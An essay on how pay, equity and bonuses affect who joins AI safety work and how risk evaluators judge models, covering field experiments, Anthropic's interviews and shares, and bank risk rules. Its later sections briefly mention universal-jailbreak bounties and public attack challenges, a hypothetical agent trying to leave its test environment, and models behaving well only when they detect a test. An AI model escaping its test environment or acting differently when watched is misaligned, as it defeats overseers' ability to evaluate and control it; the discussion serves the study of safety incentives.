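Deserranno attributes the difference to what people already knew about the job. BRAC and the post were new to the Ugandan villages, so people used the pay to guess what the work was for. In a separate experiment with 6,844 women, those who saw the maximum pay were 17% more likely than those who saw the minimum to think that health promoters did the job for money rather than to improve health. The Mexican and Zambian applicants were considering salaried posts with a government they knew, so they learned less about the job's purpose from better terms.

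The applicants' abilities may also have mattered. Women in the Ugandan villages differed little in education and income, so there were few exceptionally able people for higher pay to attract. In Zambia, the career posters did attract more able people, and the hiring panels selected them.

The studies also measured motivation differently. A woman's donation of her own money is better evidence of her motives than an applicant's answers in an exam, so the Mexican result is the least convincing on this point. Deserranno also cites a study of public-service jobs in Denmark by Barfort and colleagues, in which higher pay made the pool of candidates more dishonest and less public-spirited. The danger therefore also exists in rich countries and with familiar employers.

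### How far the experiments apply to AI safety

The Zambian result depends on a gap between what the job pays and what able applicants could earn elsewhere. That gap exists at FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute. If either raised its salaries by a third, a strong machine-learning researcher who joined would still earn less than she could elsewhere, so her application would still be evidence that she cares about the work. At OpenAI or Anthropic, she may give up no pay. The Zambian result therefore supports higher pay at poorly paid safety organisations, but it offers little reassurance about frontier AI companies.

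Like work at a frontier AI company, the Ugandan job combined a social purpose with selling things. A candidate who hears mostly about the money may conclude that the selling matters more. This is less likely at Anthropic, whose views on AI risk are widely known, than at a little-known safety start-up. If such a start-up makes a generous offer without clearly explaining its mission, it could put off the people it most wants to hire.

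AI safety work differs from the Zambian health work most in how easily a supervisor can judge it. Researchers could count a health worker's visits and weigh the children in her area, but much safety work is hard to check. Career-minded recruits may do excellent work when others can see it, but we can't learn from the Zambian experiment how careful they would be when nobody could.

The applicants also had very different alternatives from those of AI researchers. In the Zambian communities, just over half of the people with enough schooling to apply had no paid work, while AI researchers often choose between several well-paid offers. The size of the effects in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effects in AI safety, though the reasons behind them probably apply there too.

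### More committed people, or a larger share of them

An invented example shows what an employer gains and loses by raising pay. At a low salary, a safety organisation attracts 40 applicants, of whom 30 are committed to reducing AI risk. At a high salary, it attracts 200, of whom 70 are committed. In both cases its interviewers judge commitment correctly 80% of the time, so it accepts 80% of the committed applicants and 20% of the others.

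| | Low salary | High salary |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 200 |
| Committed applicants | 30 | 70 |
| Committed people accepted | 24 | 56 |
| Uncommitted people accepted | 2 | 26 |
| Committed share of those accepted | 92% | 68% |

The high salary brings in more than twice as many committed people, but they make up a smaller share of the total. If the organisation has ten jobs and fills them at random from the people it accepts, it can expect about nine committed staff at the low salary and seven at the high one. If it has 60 jobs, the low salary leaves 34 empty, while the high salary fills them all with about 41 committed people and 19 others.

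The better choice also depends on how much harm an uncommitted person can do. Suppose the organisation can hire everyone it accepts, and ignore the cost of salaries. The high salary adds 32 committed people and 24 uncommitted ones, so it is still the better choice unless each uncommitted person does at least a third more harm than a committed person does good. In most jobs, someone who came for the money does useful work too, so the high salary is clearly better.

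A large red-teaming group should therefore usually prefer the high salary, because others can check whether an attack on a model works, whatever the attacker's motives. A small team that advises on whether to release a model should care more about the share. One member who plays down a warning could undo the work of several careful colleagues, and the others might never find out.

Better interviews reduce the conflict. If they were right 95% of the time, about 67 of the 73 people accepted at the high salary would be committed, or 91%. But high pay gives people more reason to fake commitment. If half of the uncommitted applicants learned to pass, the organisation would accept 65 uncommitted people and 56 committed ones. The example also assumes that all committed people are equally able. If the extra applicants are more able, as they were in Mexico and Zambia, the case for the high salary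 is stronger.

### Whether pay weakens the motives of existing staff

The best-known experiments on crowding out are in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000). They gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who received only a fixed fee for taking part got about 28 right. Those also promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23 right, while those promised one or three shekels got about 34. In a second experiment, pairs of school pupils collected money for charity. Unpaid pairs raised an average of 239 shekels. Pairs promised 1% of what they collected, paid from the researchers' own funds, raised 154, and those promised 10% raised 219.

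One possible reason is that payment spoils the pleasure of doing good. *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025) describes this as a loss of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving. A pupil who would feel generous collecting donations unpaid may feel that she has a badly paid job if she receives a small commission.

Later research suggests that such cases are unusual. In 2013, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim reviewed field studies of rewards for giving blood and found that nearly all the rewards increased donations. Ashraf and colleagues cite a study in which better promotion prospects made Indian civil servants more effective. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a study of health services, found that financial incentives mattered but that changes to recruitment had little effect.

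A 2014 meta-analysis of 183 studies by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford found that intrinsic motivation still predicted performance when people also received incentives. Incentives better predicted how much work people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. This is a reason for caution about paying safety researchers by the number of tests they run, but not about paying them a good salary.

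The students' results also concern very small payments. A researcher whose salary rises from $300,000 to $450,000 was already paid for her work, and the raise is unlikely to insult her. A closer parallel is offering $20 to someone who has been reviewing colleagues' safety research for free. For salaries, selection is probably the more important effect.

### Anthropic's question about money

Anthropic now has to deal with how very high pay affects who applies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general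 question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. Interviewers have suggested questions rather than a script, which may explain the difference.

Two former employees told Axios that the question had not always been part of the interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, suggest that interviewers were asking it by 2025. A safety decision could hurt the share price. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety.

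The question is a weak test of motives because candidates can easily give the right answer without meaning it. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. If the account is true, the question may count against honest people and favour those who guess what Anthropic wants to hear. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching to help them get hired.

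The question may work better as a warning, because someone who learns that Anthropic might sacrifice its share price can look for a job elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak describe this kind of matching.

Applicants' past behaviour is harder to fake than their answers to questions. In Uganda, recruits who had volunteered in health work were 13 percentage points less likely to drop out than those who had not. An AI company could similarly give weight to a candidate who did safety research before it paid well, or who left a better-paid job to do it. However, this would favour people with private means and overlook those who became interested recently.

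Anthropic also does not let candidates negotiate their pay, according to Axios. In 2025, when Meta was making very large offers to AI researchers, Amodei refused to match them. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* quotes him as saying that Meta was trying to buy something money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission". It also cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

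These retention figures are weak evidence of commitment. Google DeepMind, which lacks Anthropic's reputation for safety, kept 78% of its staff, and people with unvested shares in a fast-growing company have a good financial reason to stay. The figures also cover people who joined before Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion, so they are of little use in judging the recruits Amodei is worried about.

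Anthropic's offers have become more attractive to people who want money. Fore gives a salary range of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior ("staff") software engineers in August 2026. By November, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* gave a range of $350,000 to $850,000 for such roles, although the advertisements may not cover the same jobs.

Accounts of Anthropic after its listing disagree about how much its staff care about money. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a report that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees had become millionaires but were more concerned about what AI would do to the world. The headline of *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) contrasts "IPO hopefuls" with true believers and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

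Screening for commitment can select people who are committed to the company rather than to safety. Palazzolo's *The Cult of Anthropic* reports that some researchers call the company's workforce "cultish" and suggests that its recruiting interviews may be one reason. A former employee quoted in The Week said that many staff think it "responsible" for Anthropic to gain more power because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit. Such people might accept a fall in the share price calmly but still be slow to tell their colleagues that a model is unsafe. Interviewers could check for this by asking candidates when they last told an employer something it did not want to hear.

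### The pull towards capabilities work

Some people in the field fear that staff who come for the money will push a safety organisation towards capabilities work. They reason that capabilities work brings in most of the revenue, so people who want money will favour it, and that these people will have more influence as they become more numerous and senior. A large payroll could have a similar effect even if nobody is greedy. A nonprofit with 50 staff needs $7.5 million a year if it pays them $150,000 each, but $22.5 million if it pays $450,000. Its leaders may start to prefer customers and investors to donors, who could stop giving at any time.

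It is unclear how much influence such staff would have. Most employees don't choose their organisation's direction, and frontier AI companies would need revenue to pay for computing power even if everyone there cared only about safety. Outsiders can't easily test the idea because the companies don't publish data on why people joined or how many later moved from safety to capabilities work.

Others fear the opposite, that low pay and scarce jobs in safety work send able people into capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. One proposal is for safety organisations to hire more people than they need, to keep the extra hires out of capabilities work. Critics reply that this would reward people for threatening to do capabilities work. Paying each person slightly less than they could earn elsewhere would reduce that incentive, since nobody could gain by making the threat.

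Hiring someone away from capabilities work may not slow that work much. If OpenAI replaces a departing engineer with someone almost as good, the main benefit is an extra safety researcher. If she is very hard to replace, her departure slows the work more, but OpenAI will also pay more to keep her.

Low pay may drive away able people, and high pay may attract people who mainly want money. These two fears are compatible because they apply most strongly to different employers. FAR.AI and the AI Security Institute risk losing able people to the AI companies, and they could raise salaries considerably before appealing to people who mainly want money. Anthropic and OpenAI already appeal to such people, so they probably have more to gain from judging candidates better than from raising their offers.

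## Company shares and the judgement of risk

Careful hiring does not remove every financial pressure on a safety researcher's judgement. Frontier AI companies pay staff partly in shares, so even a committed researcher may lose money when she warns that a model is dangerous. In *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (LessWrong, 2024), Adam Scholl proposes that companies pay cash instead to the people who judge risk.

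### The argument for cash

Scholl's argument has four steps:

1. Nearly everyone at an AI company holds equity in it, including the people who decide whether a model is safe to build and release.
2. That equity will probably lose value if the company stops building or releasing models.
3. The people whose job is to sound the alarm may therefore lose a great deal of money by doing so.
4. Cash does not fall in value with the shares, so paying these people in cash would remove the conflict.

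Anthropic and OpenAI offer equity to their safety staff, as their job advertisements show. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic has warned investors its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurts shareholders in the near term.

The argument establishes that evaluators have a conflict of interest, but not that they are biased. Someone could accept every step and still believe that most evaluators report honestly. The case for cash would then be that it removes a temptation and gives outsiders, who cannot see why an evaluator reached her verdict, one less reason to doubt it.

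### What a warning can cost

In an invented example, an evaluator with $2 million of unvested shares in her company thinks it should halt work on a new model. A halt would cut the value of her shares by 30%, or $600,000. There is a 50% chance that the company will follow her advice, so recommending a halt costs her $300,000 on average.

This calculation assumes that the company will not halt unless she recommends it. If there was already a 20% chance of a halt, her advice adds only 30 percentage points to that chance, and the expected cost falls to $180,000. The conflict is most severe for the people the company listens to, since a junior evaluator whose opinion rarely changes anything has little to lose by giving it.

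Shares also give her a reason to prevent disasters. If the company releases the model and an accident halves the share price, she loses $1 million. But if her shares were all she cared about, she would prefer the halt only when the chance of such an accident was above 60%, because the halt would certainly cost her $600,000. Shares therefore encourage caution about risks that are very likely to hurt the company. People who could die in the accident would want a halt at far lower odds.

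Executives have much more at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares, including some options, for Dario Amodei at the end of September 2026. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, they would be worth about $20 billion before subtracting the cost of exercising options or any gifts to charity. A 30% fall in the share price would cost him about $6 billion, roughly 10,000 times the evaluator's loss. Paying evaluators in cash would make their advice more independent, but it wouldn't reduce the stake of the person deciding whether to follow it.

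### What cash would not change

If the company replaced the evaluator's shares with $2 million in cash on the same schedule, a fall in the share price would cost her nothing, but she could still lose the money by losing her job. If a warning carried a 5% chance of dismissal, and dismissal meant losing the $2 million she had yet to receive, the warning would cost her $100,000 on average, whether the company owed her shares or cash. The company could reduce this loss by paying her more each month and promising less for later years.

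Her colleagues would still have shares. If 500 of them hold $2 million each, a halt that lowers the share price by 30% costs them $300 million in total, and many will know that she recommended it. She may also worry about her reputation, since a false alarm is embarrassing and a correct warning may look like a false alarm if the company heeds it and nothing goes wrong.

An employee who assesses risk at an AI company may have other investments tied to AI, such as shares in chipmakers or an index fund dominated by technology companies. Scholl would like these employees to sell those too, but accepts that this is difficult when AI companies make up so much of the market. He considers shares in the employer a more serious problem because an employee usually has much more influence over her own company's value than over the value of others.

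### Whether the companies could afford it

Start-ups often pay in shares because they are short of cash. That is no longer much of an excuse for Anthropic, which had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Glass.ai estimated that 119 people at Anthropic worked on safety. Replacing $400,000 of shares a year with cash for each of them would cost about $48 million a year, or 0.04% of Anthropic's cash. Even with ten times as many safety staff, the yearly cost would be less than 0.5% of it.

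It is harder to decide how much cash a grant of shares is worth. The researcher in the first pay example, who joined an invented company, received 20,000 shares worth $500,000 at the time of the offer. When the company listed at $80 a share, her shares were worth $1.6 million. If she had taken $500,000 in cash, she would have missed a gain of $1.1 million. She would also have avoided the risk of a loss, but people who join a fast-growing company usually expect its shares to rise, and some would refuse cash of equal value. The company could offer more cash at the start, but it could not promise to make up the difference later, because her pay would then depend on the share price again.

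The company would also have to define who counts as a risk evaluator. An engineer may test models for three months and then return to building them, and a product manager with no safety duties may have more say over a release than anyone who tested the model. If cash pay covered only people with "safety" in their job titles, it would miss some of the people with the most influence over releases. A better rule might cover everyone who signs off on a risk assessment or votes on a release, and the company would have to list those people.

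### Scholl's question to Carlsmith

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He had spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. He believed that the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives.

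On 4 November, Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking equity at all. Scholl thought that someone evaluating Claude's character should make sure they would not lose a fortune if they concluded that further training was unsafe.

Carlsmith replied on 15 November that the conflict was real. It might bias his beliefs about how dangerous a model was, and even if his beliefs were accurate, it might lead him to favour what was good for a shareholder over what was good for the world. He thought that refusing equity would solve much of the problem, although a salary can also make people reluctant to cause trouble. He added that it could be useful for outsiders to see that he had no equity.

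Even so, he decided to accept the equity for the time being. He could give some of the money away, and he valued the security, the freedom to choose later jobs or fund his own projects, and the ability to help his family and perhaps raise children. He promised to keep thinking about it and said he might sell or give up the shares if his role or the wider situation changed. Neither he nor Scholl appears to have announced a change of position since.

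Many of Carlsmith's reasons for valuing the shares apply equally to cash, since a cash payment of the same value would also buy security and support a family. These are reasons to refuse a large pay cut, which is what giving up equity means when the company offers nothing in its place, but they do not count against Scholl's proposal that companies offer cash instead.

### Whether shares matter less than colleagues

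Another Anthropic employee with equity doubted that it affected his decisions much. When he argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, he did not notice himself thinking about his shares. He reasoned that if money drove him, he would try harder to reduce his taxes. He thought that his friends, colleagues and wish to keep a prestigious job distorted his views far more, and that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had perhaps ten times the effect of equity.

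Someone replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not noticing an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. This seems right, and the employee partly conceded it, since he did not expect outsiders to take his word for it. His point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what he does rather than what he notices, but a person can neglect his tax return and still be slow to accept a conclusion that would cost him $600,000.

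He may be right that colleagues matter more than shares, but nobody in the discussion had measured either effect. A company can change how it pays an evaluator much more easily than it can change who her friends are. The bias from shares may therefore be worth removing first, even if it is smaller.

Participants also discussed whether ordinary decency would be enough. Few people would knowingly risk human survival for money, but an evaluator rarely faces so clear a choice. She may have an ambiguous test result, a deadline and several reasonable arguments for going ahead. In such conditions, honest people can talk themselves into the decision that benefits them financially, which is partly why conflict-of-interest rules exist.

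Equity can also make a warning more persuasive. An evaluator who recommends a halt can tell her colleagues that it would hurt her shares as much as theirs. This works best inside the company, because outsiders often suspect that people at AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, and a speaker with shares cannot easily answer that charge. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

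### Four possible policies

Carlsmith distinguished four policies that people often treat as the same, and he was unsure which would be best. The table applies them to two researchers who would each normally receive $400,000 in salary and $400,000 in shares a year.

| Policy | Safety researcher receives | Capabilities researcher receives |
|---|---|---|
| No employee holds equity | $800,000 in cash | $800,000 in cash |
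| Safety staff get equal pay in cash | $800,000 in cash | $400,000 in cash and $400,000 in shares |
| Safety staff get lower pay | $400,000 in cash | $400,000 in cash and $400,000 in shares |
| Safety staff face pressure to give up equity | $400,000 in cash if she agrees; otherwise also $400,000 in shares | $400,000 in cash and $400,000 in shares |

If no employee held equity, neither executives nor evaluators would have this conflict of interest, and an evaluator's warning would no longer cost colleagues money. This is the most thorough policy but the least likely to be adopted, because founders would have to give up stakes worth billions. Outside investors would still want the company to grow and could press its leaders to release models.

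Scholl essentially proposes giving safety staff equal pay in cash instead of shares. This removes evaluators' financial stake in the company without making them poorer. It could also help recruit people who dislike risk, although it would deter those who expect the shares to rise sharply.

Lower pay for safety staff removes the same stake, but Carlsmith worried that it would make safety work less attractive to strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also care about money. In the table, such a person could double her pay by moving to capabilities work. The company would probably have fewer good evaluators as a result.

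Pressing people to give up equity voluntarily seems the worst of the four policies. The people most likely to agree are the most conscientious, whose judgement the money was probably least likely to sway. Those who care most about the money would keep their shares and their conflict of interest. The policy also rewards people who are good at resisting peer pressure, and the value of any surrendered shares goes to the company's other shareholders.

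### Selling early, blind trusts and delayed pay

An evaluator who plans to sell her equity as soon as possible may have to wait. Before a company lists on a stock exchange, contracts often forbid employees to sell their shares or borrow against them, except when the company arranges a tender offer. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company and was trying not to think about the vested OpenAI equity he could not sell.

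A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, but an evaluator still cannot sell those that have not vested. She may also know unpublished test results, and trading on them could be illegal. The usual solution is a plan that fixes sales in advance, like those Anthropic requires of most staff. If she sold all her shares on the day they vested, she would keep no shares from past pay, but the value of the $2 million still to vest would depend on the share price.

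Some people also have reasons to keep their shares. *All of Adam_Scholl's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an earlier exchange with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Scholl asked whether Karnofsky was trying to sell the family's equity, given his influence on AI policy. Karnofsky replied that the shares were his wife's, that they carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial while married to Anthropic's president, with or without equity. Selling would not remove the conflict created by the marriage, but it would reduce what the family could lose from a pause in AI development. The voting rights are a weaker reason to keep the shares since Anthropic's listing, because the founders now hold most of their voting power through a separate share that has no financial value.

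In a blind trust, an independent manager looks after someone's investments without telling her what they are. This works only if the manager can sell what she put in and buy something else. If the trust contains only Anthropic shares that nobody can sell for six months, she knows what she owns and what would reduce its value. Unvested shares cannot go into the trust because they are not yet hers.

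A company could instead delay part of an evaluator's pay for several years and cancel it if a model she approved caused serious harm. Suppose it holds back a cash bonus of $300,000, and she is considering a model with a 1% chance of a serious accident. Approving it costs her $3,000 on average, far too little to offset the $300,000 that a warning costs her in the earlier example. Delayed pay therefore works better for common failures than for rare disasters. It may also tempt her to play down a fault she discovers after approving the model. If the delayed pay is in shares, her original conflict of interest lasts longer.

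Some experimental evidence also suggests that delay weakens incentives. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked loan officers in India to assess loan applications. Rewards for good decisions made the officers screen more carefully, but the effect was smaller when the rewards came later.

### Trustees without shares

Companies can also give some power to people with no financial stake. Anthropic does this through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders who help choose its board. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company. When it announced that the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke was joining, it said that trustees hold no equity, do not share in profits and receive pay only for their time and service.

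The trust's power comes from a special class of shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that these shares let the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust could elect and remove most of the board by the time of the listing, but its shares brought it no income.

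A trustee loses nothing when Anthropic's share price falls, so the trustees avoid the problem in the evaluator example. But they do not decide whether to release a model and, as NDTV Profit notes, they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. They can replace directors, who can then replace him. The ban on equity also does not cover the whole board, which includes Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The directors whom the trust chooses also have duties to shareholders. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that because of these duties they could probably not act as drastically as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Israel said this to reassure investors, but it may worry people who want the trust to restrain the company.

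Shareholders may also be able to overrule the trustees. TIME reported that a large enough majority of voting shareholders could rewrite the trust's rules without its consent. After the 2026 filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If so, people with large holdings could overrule trustees who hold no shares. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

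OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows the risk of relying on disinterested directors alone, because directors without a financial stake can lose to employees and investors who have one. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and they dismissed Altman because they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept his seat. The staff may have acted out of loyalty or because the board explained itself badly, so the episode does not prove that equity was the cause.

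Trustees and directors also depend on what staff tell them. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee in October 2026 were Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Neither is likely to test a model himself. If an evaluator with $2 million in shares describes an alarming result as inconclusive, the committee may never learn that it was alarming.

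### How banks pay the people who check risk

Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. A risk manager's bonus could depend partly on the profits of the department whose loans or trades she reviewed, so blocking a profitable trade could reduce her own pay.

In 2009 an international group of regulators, now called the Financial Stability Board, published principles for pay at large financial firms. One of them requires firms to pay risk-control staff "in a manner that is independent of the business areas they oversee". It also says that their pay should be high enough to reflect the importance of their role. The European Union's 2013 capital requirements directive has a similar rule, which requires banks to reward control staff for achieving the objectives of their own jobs, "independent of the performance of the business areas they control".

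The evidence that this works is encouraging but indirect. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, rated the strength and independence of risk management at large US banks. The rating included the chief risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, along with other factors such as the risk officer's rank. Banks with higher ratings before the crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. However, cautious banks may both pay risk officers well and make safer loans. The study is therefore better evidence for powerful risk departments than for any particular form of pay. The effect of the later rules is also hard to isolate, because regulators changed banks' capital requirements and bonuses at about the same time.

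The bank rule would not go far enough for AI companies. It separates a risk manager's pay from the results of the department she checks, but not from those of the bank as a whole. EU rules require banks to pay at least half of many senior employees' bonuses in shares or similar instruments. This may be tolerable at a large bank with many businesses, where a risk manager with $2 million in shares would lose $2,000 by blocking a deal worth 0.1% of the bank's value. But an evaluator at Anthropic who recommends halting its main model is judging the source of most of the company's value, so her pay can't be independent of what she checks unless it is also independent of the share price.

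### Whether any AI company has adopted the rule

As of late November 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have announced that it pays its risk evaluators only in cash. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertised safety jobs with equity that year. A company could have made private arrangements with particular employees, but these would not reassure outsiders who do not know about them.

The conflict is probably weaker at Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, also earns a lot from advertising. A delay to one AI model would normally affect Alphabet's share price less than Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's evaluators can still lose money from a delay if investors value Alphabet mainly for its prospects in AI.

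Anthropic has accepted that some people who oversee its handling of risk should have no financial interest in the company. It applies this rule to a handful of trustees, who have never tested a model for the company, but not to the evaluators whose results the trustees depend on. OpenAI could adopt the same rule for its evaluators without changing its ownership or board. Either company could start with the few people who sign its risk assessments, and publish the terms.

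## Rewards and penalties for finding and reporting danger

Paying risk evaluators in cash would remove their stake in the share price, but the company would still have to decide whether to tie any of their pay to results. It could pay a bonus for each dangerous flaw a researcher finds, or for each year without an accident. Economists have studied results-based pay in schools, factories and sales teams.

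### Why a bonus can make work worse

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of a job well. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests did not measure.

In the model, a worker divides her attention between two tasks, and her employer can measure the results of only one. She finds an hour of effort equally taxing on either task. She likes her work enough to do some of it without a bonus.

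A worker on a fixed wage gains nothing by favouring one of her two tasks, so she is willing to divide her time as her employer asks. Suppose the employer can measure the results of only one task and adds a bonus for each unit of that result. Only time spent on the measured task now earns her extra money, so she moves all her time to it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that this is true even if the worker does not mind financial risk.

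A hypothetical safety researcher works 40 hours a week. She spends 20 hours trying known attacks on a model, which are easy to count, and 20 looking for dangers that nobody has listed. If the value of her week equals the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other, it is 400. A bonus for each attack tried leads her to spend 45 hours on known attacks and 5 on unlisted dangers. The value of her week falls to 225, although she works 10 more hours and her measured output has more than doubled.

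Real workers would probably shift less effort to the measured task than the model predicts, because many care about the unmeasured task and a good supervisor may notice if they neglect it. Trying known attacks may also make it easier to spot new dangers. If so, a bonus for trying known attacks could improve both, and the best bonus in the model is larger in such cases. Fixed pay is less attractive when staff do very little without a bonus.

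Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers can reduce the problem by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another. An AI company could therefore pay some red-teamers partly by results and pay a fixed salary to the people who judge whether a model is safe to release.

### Paying for an absence of incidents

Suppose a company pays each of its safety researchers a $100,000 bonus for every year without a serious incident. If carelessness raises the chance of one from 1% to 2% a year, the researchers still have a 98% chance of collecting the bonus, and its expected value falls by only $1,000 each.

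The bonus has a much stronger effect on how the team records borderline events. Suppose a monitor detects an AI agent trying to leave its test environment, and the team has to decide whether to record a serious incident or a near miss. Recording a serious incident would cost the six researchers $600,000 in total.

Many factories have had similar schemes. In 2005 an explosion at a refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. Business Insurance's *Rate based safety programs may discourage reporting* (2012) notes that the refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates. Most workplace injuries come from things like falls and cuts, so a refinery can have a low injury rate while the risk of an explosion grows. The injury rate was therefore a poor measure of the danger at Texas City, though the bonuses did not necessarily contribute to the disaster.

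The evidence that such bonuses lead workers to hide injuries is weaker than many people assume. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found six studies of the effects of safety incentives. Only two examined injury reporting, and both concluded that the schemes had no effect on it. GAO also estimated that 22% of US manufacturers had schemes that rewarded low injury rates in 2010.

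Experts and industry officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that rewards for low injury rates may discourage reporting. The head of the US workplace safety regulator agreed. According to the lawyers Downs and Conn, he strongly disapproved of prizes for workers who reported no injuries and bonuses for managers who lowered injury rates. The regulator also barred employers with such schemes from programmes that exempt firms with good safety records from routine inspections.

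A later survey, published by Lipscomb and colleagues in 2013, suggests that punishment may affect injury reporting more than prizes do. It covered 1,020 apprentice carpenters in US union training programmes. Injury reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt, while safety prizes made little difference. Fewer than half of the apprentices said that people at their workplace reported injuries all or most of the time.

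The carpenters were describing their own workplaces, and the employers that punished injuries may have been worse in other ways too. Still, an AI company that wants honest incident reports should probably worry more about how it treats the people who report them than about small bonuses. It could also reward staff for reporting near misses or suggesting improvements, as 14% of manufacturers did for similar behaviour in GAO's survey. Some staff would report trivial events to earn the reward, but ignoring those reports is easier than discovering incidents that nobody reported.

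### Paying for flaws found

A safety team rewarded for the number of flaws it finds has an incentive to report one flaw as five, or to spend its time on weaknesses that are easy to find and do little harm. If it helps engineers build a safer model, it will have fewer flaws to find and will earn less.

Bounties paid to outsiders avoid some of these problems. An outsider has no other duties to neglect, and the company can set a price for a particular kind of flaw. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

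OpenAI made a similar offer in July 2025 for its ChatGPT agent. It promised $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got answers to all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. Participants had to keep their findings confidential. For ordinary security flaws, such as ways to steal customers' data, OpenAI had raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 that March.

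Bounties can reveal flaws, but an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a model is safe. When Anthropic first tested a system for blocking jailbreaks, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break a prototype for a prize of up to $15,000, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total. The second group was not necessarily more skilled, since the two versions differed, but Anthropic needed many more attackers to learn how the newer version could fail.

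The sums are small by the standards of the field. A researcher with a salary of $400,000 earns $25,000 in less than a month. If 100 equally skilled people each spend 20 hours competing for one $25,000 bounty, each can expect to earn $12.50 an hour. People who take part for the challenge or reputation may not mind, but a company can't count on them to do the slow, repetitive parts of testing.

Bounties also work only for flaws that the company can describe in advance and verify. An outsider with ordinary access can demonstrate a jailbreak in an afternoon, but would have much more trouble proving that a model behaves well only because it has detected a test.

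### Prizes for research

Prizes can reward work that is harder to specify. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get an AI system to reveal what it knows when its ordinary answers might be misleading. None of the 197 proposals it received solved the problem, but it paid out $274,000 for ideas the judges thought were promising. That averages about $1,400 per proposal received, so entrants needed another income.

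The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began the same year, had a more measurable goal. It offered up to $100,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers gave eleven third prizes of $5,000 and none of the larger awards. Researchers at Google then tested the winning tasks on a bigger model and found that performance improved again on six of the eleven.

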